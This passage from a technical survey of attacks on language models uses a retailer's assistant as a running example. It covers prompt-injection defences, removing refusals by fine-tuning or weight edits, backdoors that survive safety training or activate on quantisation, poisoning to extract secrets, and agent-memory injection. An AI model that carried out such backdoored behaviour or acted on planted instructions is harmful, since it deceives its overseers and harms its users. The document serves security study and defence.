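PIGuard and MELON score well in the table, but both usually failed against the adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues. MELON checks the agent's actions rather than the documents themselves. It runs the agent a second time without the user's request and blocks actions that appear in both runs, on the assumption that the planted text caused them. In He and colleagues' tests, the extra run made each task take roughly two to three times as long as with PIPETTE.

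As with distillation accounts, false alarms can far outnumber correct detections. If one page in 100,000 contains an injection and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it would discard about a thousand harmless pages for every malicious one it caught. Manipulated search rankings would lower that ratio, since agents would encounter malicious pages more often.

#### Limiting what text can cause

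The third approach assumes that the model will sometimes follow planted text, and limits what can happen when it does. Damianakis and Psounis describe a working assumption among practitioners that no training makes an agent safe if it has private data, reads untrusted material and can send information out. The developer can remove one of the three. The retailer's assistant needs to read the customer's emails and product reviews, but it doesn't need to send messages to arbitrary addresses.

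CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, goes further by splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted documents and extracts the values the plan needs, but it can't use any tools. If a customer asks for a refund on a broken kettle, the plan might be to find the order, look up the refund period and pay if the order is recent enough. An instruction in a review to refund another order would not be carried out, because the plan contains no such step.

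In He and colleagues' tests, CaMeL held the average attack success rate to 1.7% on Qwen3-4B and 1.3% on Llama-3.1-8B. Because its protection comes from the structure of the program, clever wording should help an attacker less than it does against a detector, but the researchers did not test it against adaptive attacks. CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack, from 44% to 37% for Qwen and from 33% to 28% for Llama. With no attack, Qwen's share fell from 62% to 58%, while Llama's stayed about the same. The loss could be smaller with a stronger model, since small models may write poor plans.

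Some tasks don't fit the design. If a customer asks the assistant to follow the return steps in an email from the courier, nobody can write the plan before reading the email. A developer who lets the plan change after the assistant reads the email gives the email's author some influence over the plan.

CaMeL also doesn't check whether a document is true. A forged invoice could supply the wrong account number for a payment that the user requested. If someone changes the refund period on a retailer's returns page from thirty days to ninety, the quarantined model will extract ninety, and the plan will run as designed and pay a refund that the retailer never meant to offer. The retailer can prevent this by taking the refund period from its own code and restricting who may edit the page.

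## Model control: changing the weights

Someone with model control can change the model, and the effects last as long as that copy is in use. A user can alter a copy for their own use, for example to get answers the original refuses to give. A supplier can alter a model before other people run it, and an intruder can alter one that someone else has deployed.

Changing a single weight can be enough to change a model's output. In the toy model with five tokens, the last layer gives token E the row (1, −1). On prompt 1, whose hidden vector is (1, 2), token D has the highest score, 4, and E has −1. If someone changes the second number in E's row from −1 to 2, E scores 5 and the model picks it instead. On the other two prompts D still wins, by 7 to 5 and 10 to 5, so a test that used only those prompts would miss the change. In a real model, with billions of weights, people find such changes by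 training.

### Removing refusals from a private copy

A model learns facts about chemistry or software during pre-training, and later learns to refuse some requests about them. This later training mostly changes which answer the model tends to give and leaves the facts in the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, observe that malicious fine-tuning often removes the refusals without teaching the model anything harmful.

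A refusal usually begins in the first few words of an answer. Suppose a model starts a refusal 99% of the time and a helpful answer 1% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples that never refuse only has to reverse those odds, because the model can already write the rest of the helpful answer.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could remove a chat model's refusals, and that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken them too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites their paper as early evidence that safeguards can fail without an attack. The online retailer could therefore weaken its assistant's refusals by accident if it fine-tuned the model on old support tickets, which contain thousands of helpful replies and probably very few refusals of dangerous requests.

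#### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed a skilled attacker who can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used the same reinforcement learning software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models.

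OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss, an open-weight model, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it to use a web browser on biology tasks, including finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. They compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. In tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, the two scored about the same on average.

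Training gpt-oss on 264 hacking challenges improved its performance on cybersecurity tasks little or not at all. The released model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. Most failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Neither the released model nor the trained one could break into the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

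OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. That conclusion depends on how good the attack was, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and that more pre-training on the removed documents might have strengthened it. They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models, since a series of small increases could still add up to a dangerous level. The result applies to one model from August 2025, and they consider it possible that even small open models will reach High if progress continues at a similar pace.

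#### Refusals that are meant to survive

Some developers have tried to train refusals that fine-tuning can't remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of which had such defences. It ran nine attacks, trying 40 settings for most combinations of attack and model. It kept only results in which the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge is little use to an attacker.

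On a scale from 0 to 1 for compliance with harmful requests, every model scored more than 0.74 under at least one attack. The best of the five defences, TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that the model still refuses afterwards. It lowered the highest compliance score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only 0.18 on general knowledge before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended one. In a few preliminary tests, larger size gave no protection. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters reached a compliance score of 0.93 after fine-tuning on 64 examples.

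Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), cited by Hossain and colleagues. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps.

Attackers may not need to fine-tune. Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and another defence, SEAM, which makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general abilities. Both defences left the harmful knowledge in the model. The researchers edited the weights directly, without training, to remove an internal signal that accompanies refusals. On one set of harmful requests, the share that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered rose from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. A request counted as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked, but ten well-chosen versions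 achieved most of the effect.

#### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering out documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more selective version passed some of the flagged documents to a classifier. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The filtered models performed much worse on the targeted topics and about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects.

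The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid a defence that the researchers had added to an unfiltered model.

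The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so a lack of computing power would stop few people. O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get. They used 24,453 existing documents from a project whose datasets and tests had cost over $200,000 to make. An attacker with the budget that Wallace and colleagues assumed could afford that, but would also need experts who know what to collect.

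Filtered models can still use information supplied in their input, and they answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers, which are meant to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful text, made this less effective, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning together with a supplied passage. Filtering also seems to work only for precise facts that appear in few documents. It doesn't reliably stop a model from producing insults or agreeing to help with crimes, since neither requires special knowledge.

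Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found no clear difference in their biology ability. A model may still learn most of the facts in a large body of text from half of it.

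Later experiments used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, from the training text. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, an attacker needed 13 times as much text to restore the knowledge after this filtering as after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge from a finished model.

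In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined document filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on the removed medical documents, which made the model worse at predicting them. The table shows how much medical text an attacker then needed to make a 1-billion-parameter model predict such text as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

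| Method | Tokens needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents and suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

Undoing suppression took about 3 times as much text as undoing filtering alone in the smallest model, and 20 times as much in the largest. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's pre-training data, or roughly the text of a few hundred research papers. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 150 times as much. The two results are hard to compare because predicting medical text is a different test from answering medical questions, and the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on those questions when the attack ended.

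### Fine-tuning through a provider's interface

Vassilev and colleagues count public fine-tuning interfaces as model control, which is debatable because the user supplies only examples. The provider can read the examples, reject some, limit the number of training steps, add its own safety examples and test the new model before anyone uses it. It can also filter the model's answers and close the user's account. A developer who has published the weights has none of these controls over a downloaded copy.

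Judged by what the user can directly change, the fine-tuning interface gives an unusually strong form of training-data control. Unlike someone who plants comments on web pages, a fine-tuning customer can write the whole dataset, start the training and use the result soon afterwards. Providers can inspect the data, but Hossain and colleagues point to research in which people wrote training examples that passed a provider's checks and still made the model behave harmfully.

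A provider can cap the number of training steps and screen out some of the harmful data, while someone with a downloaded copy faces no such limits. One *TamperBench* experiment shows how much these limits could matter. Hossain and colleagues weakened an attack by allowing at most 64 training steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. After they tuned its settings, a defence called Booster reduced compliance from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. When they lifted the limits, compliance was at least 0.82 with every defence they had tuned.

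NIST's label therefore more accurately describes what the user achieves than what the user controls. A provider that treated its interface like a published weight file would overlook its best defences. The retailer could make the opposite mistake if it listed its fine-tuning account only under training data, because it might forget that one employee with a password can replace the model behind the assistant.

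### Publishing the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets full model control over a copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public. The developer also can't see what people do with their copies, and a fix reaches only those who choose to install it. One skilled person can remove the model's refusals and share the modified model with thousands of people who couldn't have made the change themselves.

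This risk depends on model size. Fine-tuning and running the largest open models take a lot of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. They found no substantial evidence that open release makes people more likely to lose control of AI systems. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, develops open models and has an interest in the question.

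Open weights also help defenders. Outsiders can check a developer's claims and do some research on how models work that is impossible through an interface. Companies and hospitals can keep private data on their own machines, and security teams can adapt a model without depending on a few suppliers. Most of what researchers know about removing refusals comes from open models. Hossain and colleagues could compare 21 open models because anyone can download them. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered models so that others could study how removing training data changes a model.

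An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones and called the techniques for limiting their risks immature. The 2026 edition, which Tse and colleagues cite, says that the benefits of openness may outweigh the additional risk. Both can be true because the additional risk differs between models. Another open model gives attackers little if equally capable ones already exist. But a developer whose model would be the first open one with a dangerous ability has a strong reason to wait, since it can still publish the weights later.

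### A backdoored model from a supplier

Many companies build on models that someone else trained, and a malicious supplier can put a backdoor in the weights before releasing them. The supplier chooses a trigger and fine-tunes the model on two kinds of examples: ordinary inputs with good answers, and inputs containing the trigger with the answers the supplier wants. Training then minimises

loss = average of −log P(good answer | ordinary input) + λ × average of −log P(planted answer | input with trigger)

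The first term keeps the model useful, the second trains it to produce the planted behaviour, and λ sets how much weight the backdoor gets. Unlike an outsider who poisons web pages, the supplier controls the entire process and can repeat it until the altered model scores as well as the original on every public test.

#### Backdoors that survive safety training

The buyer may train the model further, as the retailer does with its tickets. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through a downstream user's fine-tuning and through safety training. The best-known test of safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues. They planted backdoors in models, one of which made a model write insecure code when the prompt mentioned a certain year. They then applied the usual safety methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and training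 on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Afterwards, they checked whether the trigger still produced the planted behaviour.

In many cases, the backdoor survived further training. Training on provocative prompts could make it harder to find, because the model learned to tell the real trigger from similar text and misbehaved only on the trigger. The defender in the test did not know the trigger, which is realistic for someone who has downloaded a stranger's model. The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive, but it did not measure how many released models contain one.

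#### How well a backdoor can hide

Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is even slightly unusual. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token triggers, and trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a supplier can plant a backdoor in a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, that testers can't find by querying it. Their first construction assumes that nobody can forge a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The supplier adds a hidden check to an ordinary classifier. If one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, the classifier gives the answer the supplier wants. A tester without the key can't produce such an input, so no realistic number of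 queries reveals any difference from the original classifier. Someone who could read the weights might still find the hidden check.

Their second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read the weights and the training data. It covers certain simple models whose training begins with random numbers. The supplier draws these numbers from a distribution that looks random to anyone without a secret key. The proof assumes that a problem related to modern cryptography is too hard for any computer to solve in reasonable time.

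If these assumptions hold, no practical test can certify that every possible model is free of backdoors. The proofs don't show that backdoors made by fine-tuning a language model are undetectable, and these may well leave traces. The two proposed approaches that Vassilev and colleagues list are to examine the model's internal workings for features linked to a backdoor and to watch for triggers while the model is in use. Even a method that reliably finds test backdoors could miss one if the supplier tried the same method before release and changed the backdoor until it passed.

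#### Changes that appear after download

A buyer can also test one version of a model and run another. To save memory, users often round the weights to fewer digits, a step called quantisation. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attacks in which this rounding activates the planted behaviour. For example, if weights are rounded to whole numbers, 0.49 and 0.51 are almost the same beforehand but become 0 and 1. A supplier who sets many weights close to such boundaries can publish a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once users quantise it. A buyer should therefore test the quantised version that it will run.

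Model files can carry ordinary malware as well. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files ran hidden code as soon as someone loaded them, and similar files were still appearing a year later. A single download can contain both malware and a backdoor in the model's weights. A malware scanner looks for code, so it would miss the backdoor, which is stored only as numbers.

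### An intruder in a deployed system

An intruder who gets into the computers that run a model can replace its weight file. If the new file has the same architecture, the software loads it as usual. Someone who broke into the supplier's servers could fine-tune a copy of the retailer's assistant to approve any refund request containing a certain phrase, then replace the original with that copy. The assistant would answer all other customers normally.

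Smith and Ingram argue that attacks of this kind are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in academic papers, once the intruder has access. The intruder can change the model until an ordinary input fools it, instead of searching for an input that already does. They may also have simpler aims, such as making the system slow or its answers unreliable.

A running model's weights are also stored in the computer's memory as ones and zeros. A memory fault that flips a single bit changes one weight, and the effect depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which will rarely matter. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which is large enough to swamp later calculations and turn the output into nonsense. Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits the damage, since the worst single flip changes a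 5 into −123.

Breaking a model by flipping bits in memory takes much less knowledge than planting a chosen behaviour. To plant a behaviour, an attacker has to know which weights produce it and where they are in memory, and must change those bits without disturbing others. Published weights help the attacker work out which weights to change. A flipped bit in memory disappears when the software reloads the model from its file, while a change to the file remains until someone replaces it.

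### Which defences stop whom

A developer can sign a weight file with a secret key, and the software that loads the file can check the signature. Any change to the file makes the check fail. The check detects an intruder's edits if the software runs it every time and the intruder hasn't stolen the key. It doesn't detect a backdoor planted by a malicious supplier, who can sign the model after adding it. Someone altering a private copy can skip the check. Memory faults happen after loading, so catching them requires error-correcting memory or repeated checks while the model runs.

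Provenance checks establish who made a model, which earlier model it came from and, ideally, what data went into it. They help a buyer avoid unknown suppliers and find every product affected by a model that turns out to be bad. But an accurate record can still omit the few examples that planted a backdoor. Access control limits who can write to the storage, log in to the fine-tuning account or download the weights. It works against intruders, but once the weights are public it no longer restricts what users do with their copies.

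| Defence | User altering a private copy | Malicious supplier | Intruder in a deployed system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing | No effect | No effect | Reveals changed files, but not later memory faults |
| Provenance checks | No effect | Exclude unknown suppliers, but not trusted ones | Help trace where a file came from |
| Access control | Works only while the weights are private | No effect | Prevents many changes |
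| Data filtering | Makes some knowledge costly to restore | No effect | Little effect |

Data filtering is the only one of the four defenses that still works against someone with their own copy of an open model, and it protects only against the recovery of particular knowledge. It wouldn't stop an intruder who wants the model to approve false refunds, because approving a refund takes no dangerous knowledge. It also wouldn't stop a malicious supplier, which does the filtering itself and can add whatever it likes afterwards.

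The retailer rents its model, so it can't check a signature on the weight file or inspect the weights for a backdoor. It can restrict its own fine-tuning account and ask the supplier how it protects the servers. For the remaining risk, Vassilev and colleagues advise treating the model as an untrusted component and designing the application to limit what a bad output can do. For example, if the refund code checks the order date and the customer's identity, it rejects a false refund whether the request came from a backdoor, a replaced file or a flipped bit.

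## Combining capabilities and turning one into another

A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears in the model's input, so an attacker who plants one also needs a way to get the trigger into that input. This often requires a different kind of access from planting the backdoor.

Suppose an employee of the online retailer slips doctored tickets into the fine-tuning set so that the assistant approves any refund request containing an odd phrase. The tickets have a 60% chance of planting the backdoor. If the employee can't use the chat box, a stranger has to type the phrase by accident, and the stranger would get the refund. If the chance of that is one in a million per conversation, it has about a 1% chance of happening in 10,000 conversations, so the chance that the backdoor is ever used is about 0.6%. If a friend of the employee types the phrase on purpose, that chance rises to 60%.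 Without the doctored tickets, the friend would have to find a jailbreak.

An attacker with two capabilities can do everything that either one permits, and can also combine them in sequence. In the notation of the formal model,

V(C₁ and C₂, B) ≥ max [V(C₁, B), V(C₂, B)]

The left side can be much larger, as it is for the employee and the friend.

A document can also carry the trigger. For example, Hu and colleagues' rare-character trigger required resource control as well as training-data control. Their file-path trigger required only training-data control, because the victims' own computers supplied the trigger.

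### Poisoning a model so that it reveals other people's data

Someone who can add training examples can also make a model memorise records that belong to other people. In one experiment in *Truth Serum* (2022), an attacker tried to recover a random six-digit number from a model's training text. This took a median of 9,018 guesses without poisoning and 230 after the attacker added 64 poisoned sentences to the training data. If a provider allowed 100 guesses a day, the attack would take three days instead of three months.

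Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, made models produce such secrets outright. Their attacker knows the words around a secret but not the secret itself. Suppose an old ticket says "Maria's locker code is 4821". The attacker adds examples with the same opening and random codes, and arranges for training to make those false codes less likely. Meanwhile, the retailer's ordinary training makes 4821 more likely. Training then minimises

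total loss = loss on ordinary examples − α × loss on false examples

The minus sign means that training raises the loss on the false codes, and α sets how strongly. The model can meet both objectives only by memorising the true code as an exception among its neighbours. In a test on GPT-2 Small, 100 false numbers raised the probability of a nine-digit secret from 7% to 92%.

The researchers compared three levels of access. In the direct version, the attacker changes the training objective and adds examples, but can't copy the private data or touch the finished model.

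Another version uses federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. Each organisation trains a copy on its own records and sends the changed weights to a server, which averages them. The attacker was one of ten participants, and the secrets belonged to the others.

In the data-only version, the attacker can only contribute examples. This is harder because ordinary training makes every example more likely, including the false codes. Al Mamun and colleagues therefore put a short string of tokens before each false example. They chose the string so that the weight changes that make the false code more likely after the string make it less likely without it. They looked for the tokens that minimise

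1 − cos(g_poison, −g_false)

Here g_false is the gradient of the loss on the false example alone, and g_poison is the gradient with the string in front. The expression is zero when the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The technique, called gradient matching, comes from *Witches' Brew* (2020), which used it to poison image classifiers. The attacker needs a surrogate, a private model with the same architecture as the victim's, to calculate the gradients.

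The table shows the results for 100 invented secrets in each of nine models. The last two columns give the share of secrets that the model gave a probability above 50%, given the preceding words. At that probability, two attempts have at least a 75% chance of producing the secret.

| Version | What the attacker controls during training | Before poisoning | After poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training objective and added examples | 0–1% | 99–100% |
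| Federated | One of ten participants | 0–7% | 83–100% |
| Data only | Added examples | 0–1% | 54–100% |

In all three versions, the attacker needs only query access once training ends. The paper's introduction gives a figure of 86% for the data-only attack on language models, but the results differ widely between models. The three Llama models scored between 98% and 100%. The researchers fine-tuned these with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of add-on weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The other six models, which they trained in full, scored between 54% and 76%.

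The conditions favored the attacker. The models had at most 13 billion parameters, training on the data-only poison ran for 20 passes through the data, and the attacker knew the exact words before each secret. The attack also used 100 false examples per secret. In a data-only test with one secret, 50 examples raised the secret's probability to only 9%, 100 raised it to 44%, and 500 or 1,000 were less effective than 100. A retailer that checked its tickets for near-duplicates might notice 100 about Maria's locker.

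Query limits help little against this attack, since a couple of questions may be enough. Differential privacy is more promising because its guarantee for Maria's ticket holds whatever else is in the dataset, including poison. Al Mamun and colleagues confirmed that training with differential privacy stopped GPT-2 Small from producing the secret. They then tried to identify the secret by requesting the loss on many candidate numbers and ranking the candidates by how sharply the loss rose when they changed a digit. This requires more query access than a chat box gives.

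The researchers describe the ranking method as a way around differential privacy, but their results support a weaker claim. With ε = 10, the true number ranked among the top 100 candidates but not the top 50. It ranked first only in two settings where they had added so little noise that they list ε as infinite, so there was no guarantee to get around. However, a real guarantee made the poisoned model perform much worse on ordinary text, with a loss of 4.81 at ε = 10 compared with 0.71 in the setting with the least noise.

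In the federated version, the server can look for suspicious updates. AlignIns, a defence that compares the direction of each participant's update with the others, removed the attacker and no honest participants. Two other defences missed the attacker, and a fourth removed honest participants as well as the attacker. The researchers report no version of the attack designed to evade AlignIns.

### Practising on one model to attack another

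The surrogate in the data-only attack gives the attacker knowledge they can use to choose better training examples, but no control over the victim's model. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) describes the same approach for attackers who know little about their target. They compute the poison on their own model and rely on it also working on the target model.

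An open model can serve the same purpose for prompts. Its weights let an attacker test millions of inputs without sending any to the closed model they want to attack. The set of permitted actions A(C) stays the same, but the attacker has a better idea of which action to choose. This works only if an input that succeeds on the open model also succeeds on the closed one, which researchers call transfer.

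*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) cites research from 2023 in which optimised attack strings transferred between models. However, in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, attacks transferred from the most resistant model to the others but not from a weaker open model to the most resistant one. An open model that is much easier to fool than the target may therefore be a poor model to practise on.

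An attacker could also practise on a copy of the target made through distillation. Because the copy is trained on the target's answers, it might resemble the target more closely than an unrelated open model does, and so be better to practise on. This is a conjecture, and the copy may not share the target's refusals.

### Writing to an agent's memory

Many agents have a memory, a store of facts or past cases that the software searches, adding what it finds to the model's input. Anyone who can change this store has a form of resource control. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, note that earlier attacks assumed the attacker could write to the memory directly, and some also required a trigger in other users' queries. Their attack, MINJA, changes the memory using only query access.

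MINJA works because some agents save past questions and reasoning in a memory that all users share. In one experiment, the attacker asks a medical agent about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, looks up B, and saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the question with shorter and shorter notes until the memory contains an ordinary-looking question about A next to reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves this record as an example and may return B's data.

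Across three laboratory agents, 98.2% of the attack questions produced a malicious record. On average, the agents followed the attacker's reasoning for 76.8% of victims' later questions. This rate ranged from 57% for one set of hospital records to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) argues that simple deduplication would stop MINJA because the attack has to store the same malicious record hundreds of times. But in the original experiments, the attacker used 10 or 15 different questions for each target and shortened the note four or five times, which makes fewer than 100 messages that are not identical. A filter that removes exact copies would probably leave most of them in place, though one that merges similar records might do better.

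Legitimate records are a more serious obstacle. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent. With an empty memory, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six ordinary records, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 7% and 0%. This test used only one pair of patients and two attack messages. In Dong and colleagues' own experiments, increasing the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100 reduced the success rate from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records. The rate stayed above 80% on another set and for the shopping agent.

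If each user has a separate memory, MINJA can't affect other users unless the attacker takes over the victim's account. An attacker with resource control can get around this separation by planting a document, because the victim's own assistant reads it and saves what it finds to the victim's memory. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote documents that make an assistant save a false fact about its user, such as a preference for a certain brand.

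Attackers' success at planting false memories varied widely. When the model managed its own memory, false preferences and beliefs were stored 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 64.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. False memories meant to change an agent's actions were stored 91.5% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 6.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The assistant then had to retrieve the memory in a later conversation and act on it. When the model saved its own memories and a separate program chose which ones to retrieve, the whole attack changed 41% to 74% of conversations on related subjects, depending on the model. It changed agents' actions in 3% to 66% of related tasks. On unrelated subjects, it succeeded at most 5% of the time.

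The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 (96%) worked on each. They checked only whether the assistant saved the false memory. The results show that deployed products can turn document text into lasting memory, but they don't estimate how often an arbitrary attack would work, because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments.

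Memory also makes resource control last longer. Correcting a doctored help page normally protects later conversations, but it doesn't remove what an assistant has already saved from the page. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) planted text in a single tool result and followed agents using five different memory systems through later tasks. All five systems were susceptible, but to very different degrees. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may also save a record of what it did, which creates a second malicious memory. Deleting the first memory would then leave the second in place.

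### Conversations, web pages and model outputs as training data

An attacker who controls a web page gains control over part of a model's training data when a developer collects the page and trains on it. Carlini and colleagues bought expired domains and showed that the collection step works in practice, but the experiments that changed a model's behaviour took place in laboratories.

Ordinary use of a product can also supply training data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of recommendation systems, which learn from what people view, like and share. Companies and political groups have a reason to fake such activity. Facebook reported removing about 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

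A chat assistant creates the same opening if its owner trains it on past conversations. Poisoning the retailer's old tickets was harder for a customer because support staff wrote the replies, but now the assistant writes them. If a customer tricks it into approving an improper refund, the log contains both the request and the approval. If the retailer then fine-tunes the next version on such logs without checking them, that version would learn to approve similar requests, and each success would make the next one easier. This loop is a conjecture, and a person who reviewed the refunds before training could break it.

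A model's outputs can also become training data for another model. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it generate sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a student model on these sequences, which contained no mention of cats, and the student sometimes acquired the obsession. They called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's interface, and also in an open Qwen model.

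The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA. It studies only open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models through its interface, so the explanation is less certain for GPT-4o. Whatever the cause, a filter that searched the training data for cats would find nothing to remove. Someone who controls a teacher may therefore be able to influence students in ways that the students' developers can't see by reading the data. The idea that a company could deliberately pass a trait to rivals that copy its model is still a conjecture.

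### When control of data amounts to control of the model

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that, in some settings, an attacker who supplies only data can do as much damage as one who sends false weight updates. They studied a form of federated learning in which each participant has a personal model and all of them share a global one. Training minimises

Σₙ [L(θₙ, Dₙ) + R(ρ, θₙ)]

Dₙ is participant n's data, θₙ is their personal model and ρ is the global model. L measures how badly the personal model fits that data, and R measures how far the personal model is from the global model.

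In a gradient attack, a dishonest participant sends the server false updates. In a data poisoning attack, they invent a dataset and then follow the training procedure honestly. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) explains that data poisoning can't be stronger than a gradient attack, because the attacker could always calculate the updates that the poisoned data would produce and send those. Conversely, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that if a gradient attack whose updates converge can move the global model to a chosen target, then some dataset can move it as close to that target as the attacker likes.

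Suppose each of ten participants has a model that multiplies the input by a single number, θ, to predict the answer. If R is the squared distance between θ and ρ, the global model is the average of the ten personal models. Nine honest participants have plenty of data that fits θ = 1. An attacker who wants the global model to be 2 needs a personal model of 11, because (9 × 1 + 11) / 10 = 2. The attacker can get one without sending false updates, by supplying thousands of examples in which the answer is 11 times the input and training honestly on them.

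The theorem assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means it has one valley instead of many, and that the learning rate is constant. It also assumes that participants can get a personal model as close as they like to the one they want by supplying enough honest data. Linear and logistic regression satisfy this last assumption, but deep neural networks generally don't, partly because different sets of weights can compute the same function. The theory essentially still applies if the developer freezes every layer of a network except the last.

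Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested the idea on full neural networks in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*. They calculated a harmful weight update and constructed images that would produce nearly the same update during ordinary training. Poisoning as little as 1% of the data reduced an image classifier to random guessing. Their attacker knew the current weights and could make new poison at every training step, far more access than someone who posts comments on web pages has.

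Even then, data poisoning was less effective overall than sending false updates. The attacker could adjust only 3,072 numbers in each image, far fewer than the number of weights in a typical network, so no image could produce some of the updates an attacker might want. Direct control of training was also more effective in *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, where it exposed nearly every secret in every model, while control of the data alone exposed about half of them in the weakest case.

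### Which conversions have evidence

The table lists the conversions in the direction an attacker would use them. "Production" means that researchers showed the step on a system in public use, not that criminals have used it.

| Conversion | What makes it possible | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Control of an open model → better prompts for a closed one | The same input works on both | Laboratory; success depends on the models |
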